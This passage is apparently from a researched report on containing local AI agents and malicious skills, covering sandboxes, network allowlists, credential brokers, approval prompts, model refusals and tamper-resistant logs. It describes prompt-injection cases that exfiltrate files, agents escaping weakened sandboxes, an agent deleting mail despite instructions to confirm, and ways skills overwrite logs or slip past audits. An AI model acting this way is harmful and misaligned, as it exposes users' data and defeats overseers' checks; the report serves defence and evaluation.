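The simplest way to keep an agent away from the user's private files is to run it in a *separate user account*, because operating systems already block each account from reading another's. The agent runs at full speed, but the user has to move files across and log in to services again. The two accounts still share the installed programs, any folder that everyone may read, and the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and hardware. They also share the network connection, so a separate account doesn't restrict the agent's internet access. The separation fails if a private folder's permissions give other accounts access, or if a flaw in the system lets an ordinary account gain administrator rights.

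*Operating-system rules* can restrict a single program. To open a file or a network connection, a program makes a *system call*, a request to the kernel, which the kernel can refuse. The Mac's mechanism is Seatbelt. Linux has several, including Landlock for files, seccomp for system calls and bubblewrap, which gives one program a restricted view of the machine. The agent can stay in the user's own account and work on the real files. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the added delay as low. These rules usually fail because of a gap in what they cover. For example, a rule that protects the Documents folder doesn't protect a password file kept elsewhere. The agent's programs also use the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let them bypass the rules.

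A *container* gives programs their own set of files, list of running processes and network settings, so they can't see most of the host. Docker is the best-known software for making containers. Containers share the host's kernel, and Prasakis considers them weaker than small virtual machines. A container also starts without the user's tools. OpenClaw's standard container lacks Node, which runs JavaScript programs, so a skill that needs Node fails until the user adds it. Users can connect host folders to a container, but OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* warns that this bypasses the file isolation. By default, OpenClaw refuses to connect system folders, places where passwords and keys are often stored, and the channel that controls Docker.

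A *virtual machine* runs a second kernel on simulated hardware. To reach the host, a malicious program has to break through the *hypervisor*, the software that runs the virtual machine. The host and the virtual machine share the physical hardware and any folders the user connects, and the agent can still damage those folders.

Virtual machines use more memory and take time to start, though stripped-down ones start quickly. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports a start time of about 150 milliseconds for those used by E2B, a service that runs agents' code. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a full virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't run or help the user fix the problem, so Anthropic moved the agent program out of the virtual machine, which now contains only the code that the agent runs. Employers also complained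 that their security software could no longer monitor what the agent was doing, and Anthropic now lets them collect logs afterwards.

The strongest separation is a *separate computer*, which shares no kernel, disk or memory with the user's own. OpenClaw can run its tools on another machine over SSH, a standard for remote login. It copies the workspace there once and doesn't copy changes back, so the user has to fetch the results. The user also has to own or rent the second machine. The separation can still fail through anything that connects the two computers, especially shared accounts. Someone who buys a Mac mini for OpenClaw and logs it in to their email protects the files on their old computer but not their mailbox.

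This order is a rough guide. Prasakis doesn't rank Seatbelt against a virtual machine, because which one protects better depends on the attack. The quality of each product also matters. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them well enough for users to know how far to trust them. Anthropic found that the standard hypervisors and system-call filters in its products held up, but components it had written itself failed.

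Sandboxes have had flaws. One in Claude Cowork exposed files on the host Mac, and Anthropic had only partially mitigated it when *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported it. Capable models also sometimes use resources outside their intended boundary. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that when recent Claude models were in deliberately weakened sandboxes with something useful just outside, they reached for it in a fifth to a third of cases.

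### Network allowlists

A *network allowlist* lists the internet addresses an agent may contact. To enforce it, the sandbox blocks all direct connections, so traffic can leave only through a *proxy*, a program that checks each destination before passing the traffic on. The list can be strict or fairly relaxed. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the company lets its own coding agent, Codex, reach the sites it is likely to need, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

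An allowlist would have stopped math-calculator, the skill whose script connected to an attacker's server. It would also have stopped an agent from downloading the password stealer in the Paperclip clones, because nobody would have had a reason to allow the look-alike address. The protection weakens as the list grows. A programmer who allows GitHub, for example, allows every project on it, including those an attacker has put there.

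Even a very short allowlist can let data out. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers to work, so its allowlist includes them. Outside researchers showed that an attacker could exploit this with a malicious file in the user's folder, containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it was going to Anthropic.

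Anthropic concluded that allowing an address means allowing everything a person can do there, and now calls an entry on the list a "capability grant". It fixed this case with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential, so the attacker's key no longer works. That kind of check requires someone to understand each service in detail. A general-purpose proxy can compare addresses, but it can't determine which of a storage company's customers should receive a file.

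### Using an account without holding its key

A *credential broker* lets an agent use an account without seeing the password or key. The broker runs outside the sandbox. When the agent sends a request, the broker checks the destination, adds the password or key, forwards the request and returns only the reply. A malicious skill that searches the sandbox therefore won't find the password or key there.

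*Airlock* (2026) describes NVIDIA's OpenShell, a system that runs agents such as OpenClaw in isolation and combines a broker with several other limits. A small helper program inside the sandbox intercepts every attempt to use the network and passes it to a supervisor outside. The supervisor checks the request against the user's policy, adds any credentials and makes the connection itself. The helper also restricts which files the agent can access. In case something gets past the helper, a separate outer barrier blocks every network route except the one to the supervisor.

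Brokers also make it easier to revoke an agent's access. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session, which the user can cancel without changing anything else. SideKernel's broker, by contrast, handles the Claude login but not the user's other secrets. Of the five sandboxes Prasakis tested, only Docker's had a built-in store for those secrets.

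A broker protects the key, which matters because a thief with a copy could keep using it long after the user deleted the skill. But the broker doesn't stop the agent from misusing the account while it has access. For example, an agent that never sees the mailbox password can still send email from the mailbox. Security researchers call a program a *confused deputy* when someone else tricks it into using its legitimate authority for them.

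The remedy is to give the agent less authority from the start. A broker could let an agent read a calendar but not change it, if either the broker or the calendar service can distinguish reading from writing. Anthropic similarly says that a company can use an agent much more widely with a database if the agent has read-only access.

### Why permissions for each skill are hard to enforce

An agent program could ask the user for permissions skill by skill, as a phone does app by app. Each skill would declare the folders, addresses and tools it needs, and the agent program would block access to anything else. Ana's invoice-total, for instance, would request permission to read the invoices folder and contact her server for tax rates. If an update also requested the browser's saved passwords, the user would have a clear warning.

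*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends such limits for every part of an agent that runs code. Its example is IronClaw, an agent program that runs tools in WebAssembly, a format that isolates code from the rest of the machine. IronClaw also restricts which web addresses its tools can contact. But the WebAssembly sandbox covers only the tools IronClaw calls directly, not those it reaches through a Model Context Protocol server. The paper warns that a sandbox works only if it covers every way a tool can affect the outside world.

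A skill's permissions are easier to enforce on its scripts than on its written instructions. The agent program can identify which skill a script came from and run it with that skill's permissions. But once the model has read a skill's SKILL.md, that text is in its context alongside the user's request and the text of every other active skill. If the model then tries to send an email, the agent program can't identify which text prompted it.

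Suppose a user has a weather skill with no special permissions and an email skill that is allowed to send messages. The weather skill's instructions tell the agent to email the user's calendar to a stranger. The weather skill never accesses the mail account itself. The agent sends the message with the email skill, which the user has approved, so every permission check passes.

The agent program could avoid this by giving each skill its own *sub-agent*, a separate run of the model with its own context and tools. The weather sub-agent would have no email tool, so the skill's instructions to send an email would fail. But the sub-agent still has to report back, and its report is more text for the main agent to read. Anthropic suggests returning structured facts, such as a temperature and a chance of rain, instead of free text. It also warns that a main agent may trust a sub-agent's report too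 readily because the report appears to come from within the same system.

Many useful jobs also need several skills to share information. An agent that totals invoices and emails the accountant needs the invoices and the mail account at the same time. The user could approve that combination, but would have to do so for each new job, and would soon do it as casually as people approve app permissions. Declarations would also be broad, because most ClawHub skills show signs of some privileged capability and would have to declare permissions that sound dangerous.

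OpenClaw's sandbox doesn't separate an agent's skills from each other. By default, each agent has one container, which all its skills share. A sandboxed skill doesn't inherit keys from the host, so a user whose skill needs one may put it in the container's settings, where every other skill's scripts can read it. Users can also run several agents with different settings. One agent could handle the user's finances with a few trusted skills, and another could try out new skills with no access to anything important. This is less convenient than using one assistant for everything, but the operating system can enforce the separation between agents.

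### What agent programs do by default

Most people keep the settings a program comes with, so the defaults probably matter more than the options.

| Program | Sandbox by default | Files, with the sandbox on | Network, with the sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Off | A separate workspace, unless the user connects the real one | None |
| Claude Code | Off | Reads most of the machine, writes mainly in the project folder | Addresses on the user's list, which starts empty, or approved later |
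| Codex | On | Typically the current workspace | None |
| Claude Cowork | On, for the code it runs | Folders the user selects | Approved addresses |
| NemoClaw | On | Writes to a few folders only | Approved addresses |

OpenClaw 2.0 shipped with its sandbox for untrusted code turned off, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). It also introduced a store for passwords and keys that doesn't encrypt them on disk. In ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026), a user who tested a September release found it set to "Default (Full Access)", which let the agent run commands on the Mac without asking.

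The same tester then checked whether the agent would stay in its workspace. The agent read, changed and deleted files elsewhere on the machine, though it refused one request to create a file there, according to ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026). OpenClaw's security check had listed the disabled sandbox, combined with web access, as a critical problem. This was one person's experiment with a small local model, but the result is what one would expect from OpenClaw's documentation.

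With the sandbox on, OpenClaw's tools run in a container with no access to the network or the user's real workspace. The Gateway and any tools the user has marked as "elevated" still run on the host. OpenClaw's developers say the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary". They probably leave it off by default because new users would otherwise find that the assistant couldn't do much. A skill that looks something up online or needs to install a package would fail in the default container.

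According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's sandbox covers the commands Claude runs on the command line, but not Claude's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages, which follow separate permission rules. Local Model Context Protocol servers run with the user's full access. Commands inside the sandbox can read most of the machine, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user forbids it. The sandbox then relies on its network limits to stop those secrets from leaving the machine.

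The sandbox can also be absent without the user noticing. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside, and some settings approve that automatically. A strict mode turns off these retries, and employers can require the sandbox for their staff. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a Linux environment.

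Codex has the safer defaults. It limits commands to the current workspace and turns the network off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Users can remove all these limits with the "danger-full-access" setting, described in OpenAI's *Permissions*. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven agent programs and judged Codex's sandbox the most serious effort among them. The sandbox keeps the folders that hold the agent's own settings read-only, even inside a folder the agent may change. That would block a skill like project-init, which altered those settings.

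Three of the eleven programs, Aider, OpenCode and Mistral Vibe, had no sandbox. A fourth, Pi, leaves sandboxing to optional extensions. Barbaste and colleagues also list OpenClaw as having no sandbox. That is accurate for its default settings, but they overlook the optional one described in its documentation.

Hardened distributions offer OpenClaw with stricter settings. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the whole agent inside the OpenShell sandbox, so the limits cover everything the agent does. The program that enforces those limits runs outside the sandbox, where a compromised agent can't change it. According to NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* (2026), NemoClaw also makes OpenClaw's settings unchangeable, keeps sensitive values on the host from passing into the sandbox, and removes tools for compiling programs and probing networks.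 Ordinary skills rarely need these tools, but a skill that compiles its own helper program would stop working.

An employer can impose NemoClaw on its staff, but an unwilling operator can simply use ordinary OpenClaw.

### Prompts avoided, tasks broken and attacks contained

The clearest benefit in the published figures is convenience. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, because commands could run freely inside the boundary. This is the company's own measurement, and it doesn't measure how well the sandbox prevents attacks. Fewer prompts should help people pay attention to those that remain. But the commands that used to trigger prompts now run without anyone checking them, so the reduction is only worthwhile if the boundary is in the right place.

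There is less evidence on how often sandboxes break people's work. In an informal survey, Prasakis asked 33 current and former users what they found difficult. Eight mentioned getting network connections to work, eight mentioned setting up their tools and logins again, and seven said that sharing files with the host was hard or slow. But nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

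In the same survey, only 38% of 68 people who used coding agents currently ran them in a sandbox. Of the 35 who had never used one, 60% had never considered it and about a quarter thought it wasn't worth the effort. Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts and a university course, and a third of them worked in security, so sandbox use is probably lower among ordinary OpenClaw users. The answers also suggest that turning sandboxes on by default would reach many people who don't object to them but have never considered using one.

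There is even less evidence on attacks. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a set of instructions that looked harmless but included reading a file of cloud credentials and sending its contents to an outside address. The team repeated the test 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times. Anthropic argues that only limits on file access and network traffic could have stopped it, because the request came from the user and gave the model no reason to be suspicious.

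That argument is convincing, because a sandbox that blocks access to the file or the address stops this attack every time. But Anthropic doesn't report repeating the exercise with such limits in place, so the 24 successes show the danger of running without them but don't measure how much protection a typical sandbox provides. Under Claude Code's default sandbox rules, for example, the command could still have read the credentials, and the outcome would have depended on whether someone approved the unfamiliar address.

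Most of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed were Data Thieves, which need both the secrets on the user's disk and a connection to the attacker. A good sandbox blocks access to both, so it would probably have stopped them.

OpenClaw's sandbox covers only the agent, so its protection against ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites depends on who runs the Terminal command. If the agent ran it inside the sandbox, the download would fail, but if the user pasted it, as the instructions asked, the malware would run with the user's full access. Most of the malicious ClawHub skills that Guo and colleagues collected used fake prerequisites, so a sandbox may have offered little protection against the most common attack there. It might even have helped the attackers slightly, since users are more likely to try installing something by hand after their agent has failed to install it.

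### An email sorter with a malicious skill

Suppose a user called Marta has an agent that sorts her email. Each morning it labels new messages, saves attachments to a folder and answers routine questions. She installs a skill advertised as improving the sorting, but it contains a malicious script and malicious instructions.

With no sandbox, the agent can reach everything Marta can. File limits restrict it to the attachments folder. Network limits let it connect only to her mail service and the model provider, and a broker holds the mailbox password.

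| What the skill can do | No sandbox | File limits only | File and network limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy saved passwords and tax records from the disk | Yes | No | No |
| Damage files | Anywhere | In the attachments folder | In the attachments folder |
| Upload the attachments to the attacker's server | Yes | Yes | No |
| Download more malware | Yes | Yes, though it can reach only the same folder | No |
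| Steal the mailbox password | Yes | Yes, if the agent has it | No |
| Forward private email to the attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write to Marta's contacts in her name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete or hide messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |

File limits greatly reduce what the skill can reach, since Marta's disk probably holds far more than one folder of attachments. Without network limits, though, the skill can still send out anything in that folder and use her internet connection to attack other people. Adding network limits prevents both and protects the password.

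The last three rows stay the same because the actions in them are ordinary uses of the mailbox. A message to the attacker goes through the same mail service as a message to Marta's sister, and the broker adds the same valid password to both. The blind-copying email skill that Liu and colleagues describe would work under all three arrangements. The damage may also spread to other accounts, because many services send password-reset links by email.

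Marta could reduce the risk further by letting the agent read and label her mail, which is all that sorting requires, but not send or delete it. If her mail service offers permissions that narrow, or her broker can enforce them, the skill can no longer forward anything or write to her contacts. It could still label a bank's fraud warning as junk, but that is a much smaller danger than having all her mail copied. With these limits, Marta would also have to answer the routine questions herself.

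Marta could give the agent partial access to her email. She could let it write drafts for her to send, or let it send messages only to people she has written to before. The second option would stop it from forwarding her mail to a stranger, but not from sending an embarrassing message to her employer or a fake invoice to a customer.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Marta's sorter can see private data, reads text from strangers, and can send messages out. In 2025 Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" and argued that an agent should not have all three at once.

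The argument depends on prompt injection. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) warns that agents blur the line between data and code. Instructions in a stranger's email can therefore make the agent collect private data and send it through the outbound channel. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, because the attacker needs private data to steal, untrusted text to instruct the agent, and an outbound channel to receive the data.

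The argument is useful because it doesn't depend on how skilled the attacker is or on whether a scanner recognises the attack. It also shows why reviewing an agent's abilities one at a time can miss a problem. Reading mail, browsing the web and sending messages may each seem acceptable alone, so someone has to consider them together.

The usual reply is that removing any of the three removes the reason for having the agent. An agent that can't see private mail can't sort it, and one that ignores text from strangers can't read most of what arrives. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) lists what OpenClaw can do for its users, including browsing the web, reading and writing files, and sending email. People install it because one assistant can do all of these.

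This objection is right about a general assistant but much weaker for an agent with a particular task. Marta's agent can sort mail without sending any, and an agent that researches holidays needs the web but not her tax records. The objection is stronger for tasks such as answering strangers' questions from private files, which require all three.

Untrusted text is probably the hardest of the three to remove, because every third-party skill is itself text from a stranger. In Anthropic's February exercise, the malicious instructions came from the user, who had copied them from an email. Limits on private data and outbound traffic are easier to enforce, because the operating system can block a folder or an address without interpreting any text.

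Removing the outbound channel prevents data theft, but the agent can still delete files or give bad advice. Money-radar's referral links, for example, didn't depend on stealing any data.

Marta could also divide the job between two agents. One would read her mail but couldn't send anything. The other could send messages but would never see a stranger's text, only a few fixed fields from the first agent, such as a label and a date. This works for a daily summary of how many bills and invitations have arrived, but not for personal replies, because a useful reply depends on what the stranger wrote.

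## Approval prompts, activity logs and the agent's own judgement

If Marta's agent is allowed to send email, a sandbox can't distinguish a useful reply from a message that leaks her mail. Catching the leak requires checking what the agent does as it works. The user can approve actions one by one, the model can refuse a harmful instruction, and software on the machine can record the agent's actions for someone to review. Each check depends on accurate information, but a compromised agent can sometimes alter that information.

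### How people answer approval prompts

An approval prompt pauses the agent until the user allows or denies an action. The agent program has to enforce the pause, because the model may not follow an instruction to wait. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox without asking and didn't stop when she told it to.

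When the program does enforce the pause, people nearly always approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates alone don't show that anyone was careless.

Anthropic commissioned a test that replaced one approval prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing approval prompts.

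Older independent research also found that few people read such requests. In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions once, just before installation. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list. Only 3% of the survey group correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant, and 42% of the laboratory group didn't know that permissions existed. Still, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues hoped that this minority would warn others through reviews, but most ClawHub listings have no comments.

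Even users who read a prompt carefully may not learn much from it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. The malicious skill math-calculator would produce a request to run calculate.py. The agent program writes the prompt, so a skill can't easily forge it, but the skill's author chooses the file name that the user sees.

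Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had given up reviewing permission details because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information. Repeated approval is therefore poor evidence that someone trusts the agent. A similar habit may develop in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed code from several agents became 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to approve work from Codex, Copilot and Devin. The similar increases suggest the reviewers had changed, though all three agents may also have improved.

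*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may still be paying attention, but to the work as a whole instead of each command. That is a reasonable way to supervise a programming task, but it doesn't help when an agent sorts email while its owner is asleep.

### Asking less often

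*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two ways to reduce the number of prompts. The user can approve a whole plan at the start, or the agent can work freely inside a sandbox and ask only when it needs something outside it. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they seem to read plans. However, they may reject plans because they dislike the approach. A compromised agent could also present a harmless plan and then do something else.

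Another approach is to ask only about actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files, sending an email or leaking a password. Claude Code's *auto mode* uses a second model to check for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent can read files and edit the current project without this check. For other actions, the second model receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. This prevents a compromised agent from justifying its actions to the second model, and keeps instructions injected into a web page from reaching that model directly. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

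Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people caught 13.6%. In an earlier evaluation on real work, Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes changes.

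Trajectory Labs, an outside company, hid instructions in content that agents read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. Auto mode also runs on Anthropic's models, so someone with a fully local agent would need a second local model to do the same job.

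Yan provides the best independent comparison of these designs. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participants. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

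| Design | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model decides what to refer | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Setting rules reduced the number of prompts but also reduced protection. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The 16 "never" rules blocked every action they covered.

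The study doesn't explain why the third group approved so much. Yan also assigned some later participants only to that group, which weakens the comparison, and the difference between the second and third groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. None of the unrequested actions was an obvious attack like stealing passwords. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that people will examine prompts carefully if there are fewer of them. A short list of things the agent may never do looks more promising. Marta, for example, could forbid the agent from permanently deleting mail.

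A "never" rule also works only if the system recognises the actions it covers. Yan built a model-based system to sort tools into categories, and in a simulation it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Yan did not test it against misleading tool descriptions, which a malicious author would have good reason to write.

### What models do with malicious skills

A model that recognised a malicious skill could refuse to follow it without asking the user. In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by giving agents 91 ordinary tasks with a malicious skill installed and 50 similar tasks with harmless skills. Ten of the 91 tasks used malicious skills from ClawHub, and the other 81 used popular skills to which the researchers had added attacks. For instance, one skill for sending status emails had a template that added a hidden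 recipient.

The agents worked in a sandbox with fake credentials and fake destinations. Before each run, the researchers defined what would count as the harmful step. They recorded a refusal or warning only if the agent reached the malicious part and explicitly rejected or neutralised it. They ran some models in a full agent program and all of them with a minimal set of tools:

| Model | Agent program | Harmful step completed, of 91 | Refused or warned | Neither, or unclear |
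|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal | 17 | 30 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku | Minimal | 27 | 1 | 63 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 54 | 2 | 35 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Minimal | 55 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex | 64 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal | 43 | 0 | 48 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal | 75 | 5 | 11 |
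| GLM 5.1 | Minimal | 73 | 10 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Minimal | 58 | 1 | 32 |
| Tencent HY3 Preview | Minimal | 48 | 1 | 42 |

Only Sonnet refused or warned in more than 10 of the 91 tasks. Even in Claude Code, it completed the harmful step in over a third of them. With the minimal tools, it also wrongly refused five of the 50 harmless tasks, while no other combination in the table refused any.

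The table leaves out two tests with OpenClaw. Zhuang and colleagues consider them unreliable because OpenClaw did not work stably with the models. The published counts for each test also add up to 100 instead of 91.

A full agent program can increase both refusals and harm because the model gets further through the skill's instructions. With the minimal tools, Sonnet often finished without either doing the harmful step or rejecting it, so it avoided harm only by luck. Haiku's harmful completions rose from 27 with the minimal tools to 72 with the full program, but this increase is harder to interpret because 56 of its runs with the minimal tools were inconclusive.

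Agents did worst when the attack looked like ordinary setup work, such as changing a configuration file or connecting a service. They were better at spotting hidden text and obvious attempts to override their instructions. This weakness matters for ClawHub users because the fake prerequisites in ClawHavoc also looked like setup work.

A model can detect many more attacks when its only job is to look for them. GPT-5.4-mini refused or warned in at most two tasks as an agent. When the researchers had it read the skills' files beforehand, it flagged 80 of the 91 malicious skills and two of the 50 harmless ones. They knew about similar attacks when they wrote its instructions, so 80 is probably an overestimate. The gap is still large enough to suggest that users should have a separate model check a skill before the agent uses it.

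AgentTrap did not include the small models that people run at home. The closest evidence is that Anthropic's smaller model, Haiku, did far worse than Sonnet in the same agent program. The open-weight models Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-Coder-Next completed the harmful step in 58 to 75 tasks, but they ran on hosted services, so AgentTrap didn't test the effects of shrinking a model to fit a home graphics card. There is little reason to expect a smaller model to be more cautious, so a home user should assume that it will usually follow a malicious skill.

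Studies of OpenClaw disagree about how much the choice of model matters. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), OpenClaw blocked 83% of attacks with Claude Opus 4.6 but 17% with DeepSeek V3.2. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) found a much smaller range, with attacks succeeding 31% to 37% of the time against three models. The hosted model, GPT-5.2, did slightly worse than the two open-weight models.

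Even a good model has limited ability to prevent attacks carried out through scripts. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) found that malicious text in a skill succeeded only 3.3% of the time against Claude Opus, while malicious code in scripts mostly bypassed the models' judgement. A model reads malicious text alongside its safety instructions, so an attacker can use that text to try to influence the model's judgement.

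### Records that the agent can't rewrite

An activity log can reveal an attack and help the user repair the damage, but it won't stop an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends recording an agent's inputs, its tool calls and their results, and the reasoning behind its decisions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* adds skill installations, credential use, network requests and changes to the agent's memory.

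No single record covers all of these. If a skill blind-copied Marta's mail to a stranger, the agent program's log could include the extra address, while the operating system would record only a normal connection to her mail service. With math-calculator, only the operating system or a network monitor would record the connection to the attacker.

The agent program's log is also the easiest to falsify. Most agents keep it in an ordinary file, which a malicious skill can overwrite. In the same study, researchers managed to tamper with the logs of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but not those of Nanobot, a smaller agent program. They also got malicious code past OpenClaw's security audit, which recognised one dangerous function only when its name and brackets were on the same line.

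A safer arrangement lets the agent add log entries but not change old ones, and regularly copies the log to another machine. Recording from the operating system's kernel doesn't depend on that log, but it has to follow every program the agent starts, because a monitor that watches only the original process can miss a script running in a container.

Activity logs also need to be reviewed. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Uber built for this. Every hour, a program on each employee's computer collects the prompts, reasoning and tool calls that agents such as Claude Code and Cursor have saved. One model quickly screens the sessions, and another investigates the suspicious ones, checking tools' source code and company policy. The system has reached over 7,200 computers and processes more than 10,000 sessions a day.

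Uber's system caught 67% of the 42 attacks in a benchmark its builders created, and raised no false alarms on the benchmark's 260 harmless tasks. With a sample that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 115 false alarms in 10,000 sessions. The system also relies on files stored on the agent's own machine. A malicious skill that altered them before the next hourly collection might hide what it had done.

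### Finding agents nobody registered

An employer can't monitor an agent it doesn't know about. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why agents are hard to detect. An agent connects to a remote service and runs commands, but so do many ordinary programming tools. An agent and a harmless script can behave identically, except that the agent contacts a language model and the script contacts a different service. If the model runs on the same computer as the agent, there may be no outside traffic.

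Agent Detector, a free Windows program, combines information about which service a program contacts, whether it also runs commands, what is installed and how it is configured to detect AI agents. In a test on one computer with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads, two simpler rules based only on behaviour flagged every harmless lookalike. Agent Detector flagged none of them and found each agent in most runs.

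Only about a third of the program's scans caught an agent that ran on and off. If scans were independent, eight hourly scans would catch such an agent 96% of the time, but an agent that ran once for a few seconds would probably go undetected. The program also misses agents inside a Linux environment on Windows. Canale and Soulis concede that a determined user with administrator rights can get around it.

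Security companies make broader claims for their own products. Shteinberg (2026), in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, says Microsoft Defender can discover more than 20 types of local agent, including OpenClaw. In June, Defender's real-time blocking covered only Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, and OpenClaw was due to be added later. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* advertises several ways to find installations, and Astrix offers a downloadable scanner that searches security logs a company already collects. These are vendors' descriptions, not independent measurements of how many agents the products find.

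### A company laptop and a home computer

On a company laptop, an administrator other than the user can lock the agent's permission settings, send its logs to another machine and withhold the rights needed to turn monitoring off. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises organisations to go further, with a separate machine, dedicated accounts, continuous monitoring and a plan for rebuilding the system. Companies also have staff whose job is to investigate when something looks wrong.

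At home, the same person is usually the user, administrator and investigator. The agent often runs in that person's account, so a malicious skill may be able to change both the settings and the log. Most people also don't know what a normal list of commands looks like. A home user could run the agent in a separate account and keep the log where the agent can't alter it, but the agent program would have to make this easy. A short daily list of new recipients, deleted files and newly installed programs would be more useful to a home user than a full log. The agent program should compile this list directly from its records, because the model might leave something out.

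### What to tell an outside party

Home users could get expert help by sending their agents' activity logs to a security company, which might notice the same malicious skill on thousands of machines. But a full log of Marta's agent would contain her email, so she would be giving the company a copy of the mail she wants to protect. Uber's system found hundreds of passwords and keys that employees had accidentally shared with outside services, which suggests that a central collection of agent sessions would itself be worth stealing.

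Agent Detector, by contrast, doesn't read the content of anyone's work, and it notifies users when it finds an agent. It can therefore show that someone is running OpenClaw, but not that a skill is blind-copying their mail.

A narrower report could include only the hashes of installed skills, the addresses that scripts contact and any connections the sandbox blocked. This would help find known malicious skills and many password stealers, but it would miss the blind-copied email. Even a list of addresses can reveal which bank or clinic a person uses.

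An employer can justify collecting more on a work computer, provided it tells staff and limits who can read the records. For a household, the narrow report seems a fair compromise if it is optional and the full log stays at home. Many people chose a local model to keep their files private, and sending every prompt to a monitoring company would defeat that purpose.

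## Controls outside the machine: online services, model access and law

Suppose a fraudster runs an agent that writes listings for flats that don't exist, answers enquiries and asks each would-be tenant for a deposit. Its open-weight model runs on the fraudster's own computer, so no provider sees the prompts. The fraudster has also removed the sandbox, the approval requests and the log.

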